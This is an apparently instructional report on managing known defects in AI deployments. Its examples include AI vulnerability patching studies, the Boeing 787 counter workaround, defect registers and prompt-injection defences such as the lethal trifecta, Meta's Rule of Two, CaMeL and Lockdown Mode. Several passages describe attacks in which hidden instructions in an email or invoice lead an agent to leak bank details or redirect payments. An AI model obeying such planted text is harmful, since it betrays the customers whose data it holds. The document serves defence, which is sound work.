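The models' success rate was 31% when the instructions correctly described the problem and the repair, and 15% when they contained wrong information about either. In the original paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known ones.

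Trail of Bits, which has an interest in the question through its work with OpenAI, published a critical review. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that 1Password had used only the default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits left out patches that appeared to use the official fix and counted 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) that blocked the attack the models had been given.

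The two percentages measure different things, and Trail of Bits itself called 86% far too generous as a measure of full repair. One of the six vulnerabilities let a user's text reach a component that would execute it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which stopped the known attack but left the dangerous component open to others. A sound fix would have replaced that component with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the vulnerability still had a weakness of this kind. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports more generally that an AI patch can stop a crash without repairing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

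Other critics questioned the study's quality. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, pointed to arithmetic errors and to earlier research that the paper had overlooked. On the blog flyingpenguin, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objected that the paper gave no baseline for the 26%. A human repair could be checked in two of the codebases, and in both the first human repair was also defective. Two cases are too few to give a rate. Yin and colleagues' figures are not a fair comparison either, because they sampled ordinary fixes, while 1Password deliberately chose hard ones.

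Wheeler cites a broader test, PatchBench, whose results fall between the two extremes. It has 213 repair tasks in C and C++ code and checks that each patch removes the vulnerability itself and keeps the program working. The best AI agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. These figures are for models from 2026 and will date quickly, since more capable versions have already replaced both models in 1Password's test.

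When someone is deciding whether to fix a bug, the work of checking a patch now matters more than the work of writing it. In 1Password's study, each attempt cost $2 to $3 and 26% succeeded, so one clean fix takes about four attempts, or roughly $10. Somebody still has to work out which of the four is clean, and 1Password argues that a person who understands the code well enough to do that could often have written the fix. In its response to the study, Anthropic agreed that patch generation had outpaced verification. It recommended testing the patched program by running it instead of only reading the code, with experts making the final check.

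### A workaround for the Boeing 787

When a fix is not ready, people can sometimes make a fault harmless by changing how they use the system. In 2015 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a fault it had found in laboratory tests of the 787. Each of the aircraft's generator control units contained a software counter that would overflow, or exceed the largest number it could hold, after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then shut down its generator as a precaution. If the units for all four engine-mounted generators had been switched on at the same time, they would shut down all four generators at once, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight.

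The FAA's order in the Federal Register (2015) required airlines to switch off the electrical power on every 787 at least once every 120 days. The FAA estimated that each shutdown took one hour of work and cost $85 per aircraft. It considered the danger serious enough to issue the order without first asking for public comment.

The order does not describe the counter in detail, but a count of hundredths of a second would take about 248 days to pass 2³¹, the limit for a common way of storing whole numbers. Switching off the power evidently restarts the count. The 120-day interval also allows for one missed shutdown, because an airline that carried out the next one on time would reach only 240 days.

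The FAA called the order an interim action because Boeing was developing new software. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then gave airlines 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install it. Once an airline had updated all six control units on an aircraft, it no longer had to carry out the shutdowns. Airlines had by then flown passengers for more than three years on aircraft with a known and potentially catastrophic fault. This was defensible because the workaround prevented the conditions for failure from arising.

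### How far these lessons apply to language models

The Boeing workaround depended on knowing exactly what triggered the failure. No unit would overflow before day 248, so an airline could schedule the workaround by date. Triggers in ordinary software are not always so clear. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions that triggered its faults changed. With a language model, a known trigger usually makes an error more likely but does not guarantee it.

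Suppose that 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly letters concern policies with more than one amendment, and that its letter-writing assistant quotes an old deductible in 3% of them. Having clerks write all 1,000 letters would prevent those 30 errors, but most of the 200 material errors a month would remain because they have other triggers, some of them unknown. A workaround as reliable as Boeing's is possible only where ordinary software can detect the dangerous condition every time. For example, a program can check whether a customer's file contains a deductible and stop the assistant from drafting the letter if it doesn't.

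Boeing could also trace the fault to one counter and replace the software that contained it. A language model has no single part that produces the wrong deductible, because the same weights also produce the rest of the letter. The insurer should still check the software around the model first. If that software is supplying an outdated policy file, this is an ordinary bug that the insurer's own engineers can find and fix.

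The evidence on faulty repairs applies at least as strongly to language models as to ordinary software, because retraining can change behaviour far from the intended repair and the deployer has no code to inspect for side effects. The deployer's own changes carry a similar risk. For example, adding a sentence about amended policies to the assistant's instructions might improve letters about those policies but make other letters worse, so the insurer should test the change on both kinds.

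Checking whether such a change has worked takes longer than it does for most ordinary bugs. If a program crashes every time it opens a certain file, opening the file once without a crash is good evidence that the fix worked. If the assistant gets the deductible wrong 3% of the time, the insurer would need about 100 correct letters in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate had fallen. Some ordinary bugs are also intermittent, including many of the concurrency bugs that developers in Yin and colleagues' study often failed to fix. Those bugs are a better guide than the Boeing counter to how hard it is to repair a model.

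Adams's reason for leaving faults alone is that most are extremely rare, which is seldom true of the known defects of language models. The wrong deductible appears about once a day, while the most frequent faults in Adams's table caused a failure every 19 months. Even an error in one letter per million would reach the insurer's customers about once every eight years, often enough to rank among the most frequent 4% of IBM's faults. Deployers usually leave a model's defect in place because they have no good repair, and they should expect to see the failure regularly.

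Adams's advice to concentrate on the most frequent faults is still useful for hallucination. A model's errors may not be as unevenly distributed as the faults in IBM's products, so the insurer could take a few hundred wrong letters from normal work, sort them by type and see whether a few types cause most of the harm. If they do, it should direct its checks at those types first. Cobb and Mills's case for testing on real use also applies, because letters that engineers invent may contain a different mix of difficulties from real ones.

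None of this works for prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the input. An attacker can put a hidden instruction in a thousand letters tomorrow, even if it would never occur by chance in a million ordinary ones. Attackers can also look for a way around any restriction, whereas the Boeing counter did not change its behavior in response to the airlines' maintenance schedule. Deployers therefore have to judge this defect by what an attacker could achieve with it, however rarely it has caused trouble so far.

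Boeing's workaround was also temporary, and a permanent fix was in development from the start. A deployer managing prompt injection has no date by which to expect a fix, so its restrictions may have to last as long as the product.

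## What should a register of known issues contain?

A restriction that has to last as long as the product may well still be needed after the people who introduced it have left. Suppose the insurer's engineers stop its assistant from drafting letters whenever a customer's file lacks a deductible, without recording why. A later manager may see only a rule that slows the work, and remove it. A known-issue register guards against this. It is a maintained list of defects, with the triggers, rate, workaround and owner of each. Makers of computer chips, medical devices and aircraft already keep similar lists, and most of what they record is useful for language models too.

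### How other industries list the defects they leave in place

Chip makers publish defects that they don't intend to repair. The July revision of Intel's specification update for Core Series 3 processors (Intel, 2026) lists 37 "errata", design defects that can make a chip behave differently from its published specification. Each has a number, a title and four fields. "Problem" describes what goes wrong and under which conditions, "Implication" gives the effect on users, "Workaround" gives any way to avoid or reduce that effect, and "Status" points to a table of planned repairs. That table marks 36 of the 37 errata "No Fix", meaning Intel has no plans to repair them. Intel offers no workaround for 26 of the 37.

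In one erratum, two counters that record how often the processor uses part of its memory count everything twice, so Intel suggests that software divide the result by two. This solves the problem completely, so Intel has little reason to redesign the chip. Another erratum can make a computer freeze as it leaves a low-power state, but only if the processor is colder than 5°C and one supply voltage is below 1.25 volts. Intel has no workaround, but the entry still helps companies that build outdoor equipment because it gives the exact conditions to test or avoid.

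Intel often notes whether anyone has seen the defect cause problems. It has seen one defect disrupt video when two cameras running at high resolution shared a hub, and another only in artificial tests. Engineers must assume that every erratum listed for a "stepping", or revision of the chip, is present in all chips of that revision. Intel keeps the errata in the document until it stops selling the stepping, then archives them and supplies them on request.

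Intel does not explain why it leaves each defect in place. Medical device makers are expected to, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). This guidance, which is not binding, covers the documents that a manufacturer submits before it sells a device. It includes a list of "unresolved anomalies", defects that the manufacturer has judged it appropriate to leave in the software. For each one, the FDA recommends recording:

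- a description of the anomaly;
- how someone discovered it and, where possible, its root cause;
- its effect on the device's safety and effectiveness, including how operators use the device;
- the outcome of that assessment;
- the reason for not fixing it, based on the risk.

The FDA counts any departure from expected behaviour as an anomaly, whether the expectation comes from a written specification or from users' needs. That makes its list easier to adapt to language models than Intel's, since nobody can specify every correct output in advance. The FDA also advises manufacturers to tell users about workarounds where appropriate.

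Aircraft electronics pass through several companies before they reach an airline, so each company needs to understand the defects that it inherits. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), which is also voluntary guidance, defines an open problem report as one that a company has not closed by the time the regulator approves the product. It sets out four classes:

- **Significant:** the problem could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules.
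- **Functional:** the problem has an actual or potential effect on what the equipment does.
- **Process:** someone departed from the planned development process, but in a way that cannot affect safety or function.
- **Life Cycle Data:** the development records contain a deficiency that did not come from a faulty process.

If several classes fit, the company uses the highest. It should resolve a significant problem before approval unless it can show that the remaining effect on safety is acceptable. The summary report identifies the affected part, describes the problem in terms the recipient can understand, and gives the conditions under which it occurs, its class and any links to other problems. For significant and functional problems, the company also lists mitigations and any limits on how operators may use the equipment. For the other two classes, it must justify its view that the error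 cannot affect safety or function.

Two of the FAA's rules suit the relationship between a vendor and a deployer especially well. A supplier that can't tell whether a problem is significant or functional, because that depends on the aircraft, should classify it as significant. A company must validate a mitigation with the company that controls it before counting it in its own assessment. For example, an insurer that lowered its own risk rating because Anthropic had changed claude.ai's standing instructions would be relying on a protection it didn't have.

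### The Post Office's error log

A detailed list of defects does little good if the people they harm cannot see it. In 2000, the UK's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, responsible for the shortfall. Eventually, 555 sub-postmasters sued, arguing that Horizon had caused shortfalls.

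Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log throughout. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) explains that staff created an entry when a problem first occurred, and records of later incidents referred back to that entry. All four levels of technical support had access to the log, according to a manual from January 2001, but the sub-postmasters had to go to court to see what was in it.

The Post Office gave several reasons for withholding the log. In 2016 its solicitors questioned whether the log existed, then accepted that it did but called it irrelevant. In July 2017 the Post Office argued that the log belonged to Fujitsu and was outside its control. It also said that, to the best of its knowledge, no issue in the log could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts. That October its barrister told the court about one example of the log's contents, a printer that worked if someone kicked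 it on the left-hand side.

This description came from Fujitsu and was badly wrong. Fraser, the judge in the case, found that the log contained many issues that could affect branch accounts. Before the lawsuit, the Post Office had acknowledged only two bugs in Horizon. By the end of the trial, its expert accepted 11. The sub-postmasters' expert, whose evidence Fraser preferred, counted 21 with a lasting effect on branch accounts. One bug in the recording of cash transfers caused at least 114 errors at 88 branches over five years before Fujitsu discovered it. Both experts found bugs by reading the log and the incident records, and the Post Office's expert called the log "a rich source of evidence".

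The Post Office told the court that it had not resisted disclosure once the log's relevance became clear, and that it had got Fujitsu to help produce a usable copy. Fraser acknowledges that the Post Office's barrister had proposed letting the experts inspect the log. But the Post Office had a contractual right to obtain the log from Fujitsu, and after 17 years of using Horizon it still did not know what the log contained. According to Computer Weekly, evidence at the trial also showed that the Post Office had known about problems and had not told the sub-postmasters.

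Sub-postmasters could not make up for the missing information. The experts agreed that some causes of shortfalls were difficult or impossible to identify from the data available in a branch. In October 2012, for example, the Post Office's management data indicated that the sub-postmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's bill payment of £76.09. The sub-postmaster paid the money but denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. Fujitsu's audit data, a full record of what had happened on the system, then showed that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. Fraser concluded that the Post Office should consult the audit data in every dispute of this kind.

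About 5,000 more log entries appeared in October 2019, after the trial had ended. Fujitsu did keep earlier versions of its entries, although it had said it did not. Old versions matter because the current version of an entry does not establish what the company knew when it blamed someone for an error.

An insurer could repeat much of this on a smaller scale. A customer might complain that a letter promised a $250 deductible, and a clerk who has never seen the register might reply that the customer must have misread the letter. The clerk should be able to search the register first and find that the complaint fits a known defect. To settle the case, the insurer also needs to have kept the letter, the policy data the assistant received and the version of the model that produced the draft. It should read its vendor's defect lists as well, and its contract should give it the right to see them.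 Such records may later count against the insurer in court, but the Post Office's experience is a reason not to hide them.

### A complete entry

The insurer can combine fields from all three industries, but it has to add some of its own. None of the three lists includes a retest date or a measured failure rate, which is central to describing a defect that appears in only some letters. Intel doesn't need a retest date because a chip stays the same after the customer buys it.

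The insurer's entry for the defect in letters about amended policies might look like this. The figures are invented but consistent with the earlier example, in which 1,000 letters a month concern policies with more than one amendment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | 17: Assistant quotes an old deductible |
| Status | Open; the vendor has announced no fix |
| Trigger | The customer has amended the policy more than once |
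| Affected version | Vendor's model snapshot of 8 September 2026, with version 14 of the insurer's instructions |
| Discovery | A customer complained on 6 October 2026; testers reproduced the error |
| Measured rate | 12 wrong drafts in a random sample of 400 that met the trigger: 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Expected number | About 30 wrong drafts a month (17 to 52) |
| Harm | The customer expects a larger payment than the policy provides, typically by $250, and may commit to repairs on that basis |
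| Workaround | Software compares the deductible in the draft with the customer's file and sends any mismatch to a clerk |
| Rate after workaround | No wrong deductible in 300 checked letters: below about 1% |
| Reason for leaving the defect | The insurer cannot change the model, and testers confirmed that the assistant receives the correct policy file |
| Owner | R. Doyle, claims correspondence manager |
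| Retest | By 1 March 2027, and before any change to the model, the instructions or the policy software |
| Related entries | 9: Assistant invents a deadline for filing a claim |

Each entry should describe the defect's trigger in terms that a clerk or a program can recognise. An insurer can count the letters about policies with "more than one amendment" and send them for extra checks, but staff would have to guess which policies are "complicated". If testers don't know the trigger, they should record it as unknown, because a workaround that covers only the suspected trigger may miss most of the failures.

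The version field includes the insurer's instructions because changing either the instructions or the model can alter the rate. Alongside the rate, the register should include the raw counts and how testers chose the sample. Twelve errors in 400 letters support an estimate for the month's work if the letters were chosen at random, but not if they were all letters that customers had complained about.

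Barrett and colleagues advise organisations to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them, so the register should include such defects. For these cases, the FDA warns that unrealistically low estimates of how often software will fail can lead to the wrong safeguards, and suggests that a manufacturer assume the worst case by setting the probability of failure to 1. This is a sensible way to record prompt injection, since an attacker chooses when to trigger it. The insurer would assume that a hidden instruction in a customer's email will succeed, and use the harm field to list what the assistant could then do, such as reveal another customer's file or change a bank account number. The possible harms depend on the assistant's access, which the insurer controls.

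The owner must be a person with the authority to act on the entry. If the rate doubles in March, R. Doyle must be able to take these letters away from the assistant without waiting for a committee.

### What a clean test proves

The entry lists an error rate below 1% because 300 letters contained no errors. This figure comes from the rule of three, a shortcut statisticians use when a test produces no failures.

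Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the test rules out high values of *p*. To find the limit at 95% confidence, look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

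*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 trials, the rule gives 1% and the exact calculation gives 0.99%. With ten trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact calculation gives 25.9%, so the rule is conservative when samples are small.

If a test of 300 letters finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%. At that rate, ten of the 1,000 letters about amended policies each month would state the wrong deductible. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the insurer would need 3,000 letters without an error, which would take three months to collect. With one error in *n* letters, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 letters.

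The trials have to be independent and resemble real work. Drafting 100 letters three times each is not 300 independent trials, because a policy that causes an error once will probably cause one again. The tester has to report every batch, because someone who keeps discarding failed batches will eventually get one without failures by luck. The rule cannot limit the failure rate under prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the input.

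### Retesting when the vendor changes the model

Every rate in the register was measured on a particular version of the model. After an update, the old deductible might appear in 1% of the affected letters or in 6%, or the error might occur instead in policies with a single amendment. Until someone repeats the test, the insurer can't tell whether the entry is accurate for the new version.

The retest should cover the workaround as well as the defect. Suppose the comparison software looks for a dollar sign followed by digits. If the new version of the model tends to write "five hundred dollars" instead, the software will find nothing to compare and may let the letter through. More mistakes could then reach customers even if the model makes fewer of them.

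The insurer must also look for negative flips, which will not be in the register yet. The FDA recommends a similar check for device software, called regression testing. Device makers can study the specification and source code to decide which cases to rerun. The insurer can't inspect a vendor's model this way, so it can't safely rule out any type of letter and has to retest a broad sample. The FDA also recommends keeping a version history with a short description of every change. The insurer can do this for its own instructions and software, but for the model it may have little more than a version name, a date and the vendor's account of the main improvements.

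Small retests can suggest an improvement that isn't real. If the new version makes seven errors in 400 letters where the old one made twelve, the error rate appears to have fallen from 3.0% to 1.75%. But if both versions had a true error rate of 3%, a drop of five or more errors would happen by chance about one time in six. The insurer should keep the workaround and test more letters. No errors in 400 would be far stronger evidence of improvement, because the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.75% for the new rate, well below the old version's interval of 1.7% to 5.2%.

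At three minutes a letter, checking 400 drafts takes 20 hours. With dozens of entries and several updates a year, the insurer probably cannot give every defect the same attention. It could retest the defects with the most serious harm before each update goes live and the rest by their scheduled dates. Scheduled dates are useful in any case because a vendor can change the filters and other software around a model without the deployer noticing.

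An entry should stay on file after the system passes its retest. The FAA calls a problem "resolved" when someone has corrected or fully mitigated it and verified the result, and "closed" when it has also been through a formal review. For the insurer, a second person could check the test before R. Doyle removes the workaround. If a later version brings back the old deductible, the closed entry will contain the trigger, the test letters and a remedy that worked before.

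### What vendors tell deployers

A deployer should not have to discover every defect for itself. Vendors publish system cards, which report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Barrett and colleagues recommend that vendors use these cards to tell other companies about risk factors and the circumstances that could lead to harm. They also recommend recording which safeguards the vendor considered and why it chose the ones it used. They accept that a public document may leave out details of security weaknesses that would help attackers, especially if auditors can see those details.

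System cards are a good source of warnings but supply only part of an entry. For instance, an insurer can copy the type of defect and the model version from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra into its register. But the card's failure rates come from other people's tasks and cannot show which of the insurer's letters are at risk or who should deal with them. The insurer has to run its own tests for a defect as specific as the wrong deductible.

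OpenAI also puts warnings inside its products. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI writes that the risks of these features "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". A developer who wants to give Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what will change, which risks may follow and when the access is appropriate.

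OpenAI's labels openly disclose an unsolved problem at the moment when a user has to decide, but they lack detail as register entries. OpenAI's announcement includes no failure rates, and a company that builds a product on an OpenAI model would not see a label there unless it added one. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides that security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk "for general use". An insurer that handles medical claims may reasonably want more protection than a general user, so it should retest when a label is removed and keep its own entry open until it has done so.

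Manage 1.4, a provision of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, addresses the same need. It calls on organisations to document the residual risks that their AI systems pose to end users and to companies that acquire the systems. The framework is voluntary, as Barrett and colleagues note, though people sometimes describe this provision as a requirement. It also leaves the form of the document open, so a vendor could follow it with a general warning that the model makes mistakes. The provision applies to the insurer both as a company that acquires a model and as one that serves end users. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor for such a document and tell customers in plain language which details in a letter to check against their policy.

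Deployers also need to pass information back to vendors and across to other deployers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals for this. The first is standard reports on flaws in general-purpose AI, with rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. The second is that vendors accept reports on a wide range of flaws and give researchers legal protection. The third is shared infrastructure to pass each report to all the companies it might concern, an idea that the later *FLARE-AI* paper develops.

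The case for sharing is strongest when many companies use the same model. If ten insurers see three unexplained errors each, they may all put the errors down to chance. Thirty similar reports in one place would be much harder to dismiss, and the vendor, which has access to the model that the insurers lack, could look for a common trigger.

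## Which tasks, data and powers should the system lose?

Once the insurer knows from its register of known issues where its assistant fails, it can restrict the assistant's scope. Scope restriction means removing tasks, data, tools or users from a system so that a defect has fewer chances to do harm, though the defect itself remains. This is especially useful against prompt injection, because the insurer can't predict how often attackers will succeed but can decide what a hijacked assistant would be able to do.

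### Tasks, data, tools and users

Taking a task away makes most sense where the assistant's errors are common or harmful compared with the work it saves. Having clerks write all 1,000 monthly letters about repeatedly amended policies would prevent about 30 errors, or one for every 33 letters. If the assistant also makes errors in 8% of the 300 letters refusing a claim, having clerks write those would prevent 24, or one for every 12 or 13 letters. The insurer should start with the refusals, especially since a wrong refusal probably does more harm than a wrong deductible. Clerks also make mistakes, so the actual reduction in errors depends on the difference between their error rate and the assistant's.

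Restricting an assistant's access to data limits what it can leak and can keep hostile text away from it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant that can look up free times in a calendar but cannot read event descriptions, where an outsider could plant instructions. For a shop's chatbot, it suggests blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

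A deployer can narrow a tool instead of removing it. The insurer's assistant doesn't need a general ability to send email if it has a tool that can only reply to the address on a customer's policy. But narrowing a tool too much can make the assistant less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. If it could run any command, it might accidentally delete many files even without an attack. Limiting it to a short list of fixed commands would make it safe from injection, but it would lose most of the flexible searching that made a language model useful.

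Restricting who can use a system removes some attackers and some people who could not recognise an error. An employee gains nothing by attacking an email assistant that has only the employee's own access, but a member of the public might try to make a company's chatbot insult the company so they can post a screenshot. The insurer could let trained claims staff use the assistant before customers do, since staff can check an answer against the policy file.

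### Why the limits belong in ordinary software

The insurer could write any of these limits into the assistant's instructions, but telling it never to send one customer's details to another, for example, only makes a leak less likely.

Such instructions may add little to a capable model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested safety instructions on six models. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 0.3 and 0.4 points on the benchmark's score, and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. The weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5. A separate guardrail helped every model more than the instructions did, adding 2.8 to 7.7 points. It wrongly blocked only two of the 429 scenarios that the models had originally passed.

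Software can enforce a limit because a language model never sends an email itself. It outputs a request such as `send_email(recipient, text)`, which an ordinary program carries out. That program can first check that the recipient matches the address in the customer's file, and refuse if it doesn't. The check gives the same result however the attacker worded the hidden instruction. Engineers call this a deterministic control, meaning a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs.

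A deterministic control covers only what its programmer thought to check. The program above would stop a letter to the wrong person but not a wrong deductible in a letter to the right one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap when they tested defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Some defences that check an agent's actions almost eliminated attacks that made it use the wrong tool, but did little against attacks that changed only a detail, such as an account number.

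### One email assistant, three rules

Suppose a claims clerk has an email assistant that reads incoming messages, looks up customers' files and sends replies. An attacker sends the clerk an email containing a hidden instruction to find another customer's bank details and send them to an outside address.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that an agent is in danger of this kind of theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The clerk's assistant has all three, and removing any one of them would stop the theft. The insurer could deny it access to customer files, let it read only messages from colleagues, or stop it sending anything outside the company.

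The assistant's ability to send data out is usually the easiest of these to remove without making it much less useful, as Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI Help*. But blocking outgoing email may not be enough. If the assistant can show the clerk an image from the web, a hidden instruction could make it put the bank details in the image's address, and the clerk's computer would send them to the attacker's server when it loaded the image. A link could leak the details in the same way if the clerk clicked it.

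Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It advises that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is broader than the trifecta because it also covers the power to change state. If the insurer blocked every outgoing message but let the assistant update customer records, Willison's condition for data theft would no longer hold. An attacker could still get the assistant to change a customer's bank account number so that the next claim payment went to the attacker. The assistant would still have all three properties in Meta's rule.

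Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which can have B and C if it reads only messages from trusted senders, or A and C if it has no sensitive data. It can have A and B if it sends email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not act without supervision. An agent can also switch combinations partway through a session. For instance, the clerk's assistant could lose its ability to send or change anything as soon as it opened a customer's file.

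Starting a new session removes the hostile text only if the agent does not carry it over. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker had put a false account number in the invoice, Tuesday's session would be unsafe even if the agent read nothing new that day.

A different rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C credits this rule to a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the clerk's assistant opens an email from a stranger, it should be able to do only what the insurer would let a stranger do, such as ask for a claim form. If it opens a message from a customer who has logged in, it can look up that customer's own file and reply, because the customer could have obtained the same information directly. The insurer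 would need a login or similar proof of identity, since anyone can forge the sender's name on an email. If the customer forwards a garage's invoice, the assistant is also reading the garage's text and should have only the powers that the customer and the garage share.

This privilege-drop rule can allow more than Meta's. The assistant could read a customer's message, open that customer's file and change the address in it, because the customer has the right to make that change. Together, these steps involve all three of Meta's properties. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a stricter version, in which an agent that reads untrusted text immediately and permanently loses the tools an injection could use. The proof shows that such an agent leaks no more than a reference agent when each injection triggers one tool call on a schedule fixed in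 advance. It does not cover some cases, such as tools whose replies depend on the request.

These rules all limit what an attacker can gain, but they don't make the assistant more accurate. An assistant that satisfied every rule could still quote a customer last year's deductible. Meta says that its rule is not sufficient against hallucinations, agents' mistakes or misinformation in a reply.

### Lockdown Mode

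OpenAI offers a restriction of this kind in ChatGPT through a setting called Lockdown Mode. It introduced the setting in February 2026 for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June it announced that it was extending the setting to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

Lockdown Mode mainly removes ways for data to leave ChatGPT. Normally, a hidden instruction could make ChatGPT open a web address containing a customer's account number, which the site's owner could then read in the server's records. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so the request never leaves OpenAI's network. Search results may therefore be out of date or missing. The setting also turns off deep research, which compiles reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online. ChatGPT can't retrieve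 images from the web or download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, its editing workspace. Users can still upload files and generate images.

Hidden instructions can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file, as OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page acknowledges. Such instructions in a claim form could make ChatGPT summarize the claim incorrectly. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect the coding agent Codex, which keeps any network access it has. Personal users can switch the mode off for a single chat, including one that contains sensitive data.

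Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable connected apps in administrator-managed ChatGPT workspaces, so organisations also have to restrict those apps themselves. Administrators can allow an app to read but not write. OpenAI advises them not to allow writing, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. For example, if the insurer shares a folder with outside repair firms, a document that ChatGPT saves there could expose a customer's details without any web request.

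Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because its limits don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting was not for everyone but was worth the loss of features for people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk. Staff who handle medical claims at an insurer would fit that description.

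### Designing an agent to read hostile text

Many useful tasks require an agent to read strangers' text and then act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs for such agents. All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Design | How it restricts the system | What an attacker might still do |
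|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and does not see their results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
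| Dual LLM | One model uses tools without seeing outside text, and another reads that text without having tools | Alter the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before the system processes any outside data | Alter data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes the final reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

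CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs. Suppose the clerk asks the system to email the customer, Mr Patel, a summary of a garage's invoice. The first model receives only the clerk's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the total, look up Mr Patel's address and send the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. A hidden instruction in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the first model writes the program before the second reads the invoice, and never receives the invoice itself.

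CaMeL also protects the data that moves between these steps. It labels each value with its source and the people allowed to receive it. Before the email goes out, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, which might require the recipient's address to come from the customer database, not the invoice. This prevents an attack in which the steps are correct but the address is the attacker's. Girrens and Wang point out that this protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the second model reports the right total.

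### What the protection costs in completed tasks

In tests, CaMeL can stop attacks completely, but it also stops a good deal of legitimate work. *AgentSys* (2026) ran it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) built a harder set of 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks. The first two rows of the table compare CaMeL with an undefended agent. The third compares Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, with and without its data-flow checks.

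| Test | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| CaMeL on AgentDyn, using GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SPA on AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0% |

The zero in the second row results from the tasks Li and colleagues chose. Each one requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a web page that tells it to log in before paying. CaMeL writes its whole program in advance and can't add such a step later, so it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of change. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, though a real deployer could allow it. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 published defences could not handle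 tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent reads.

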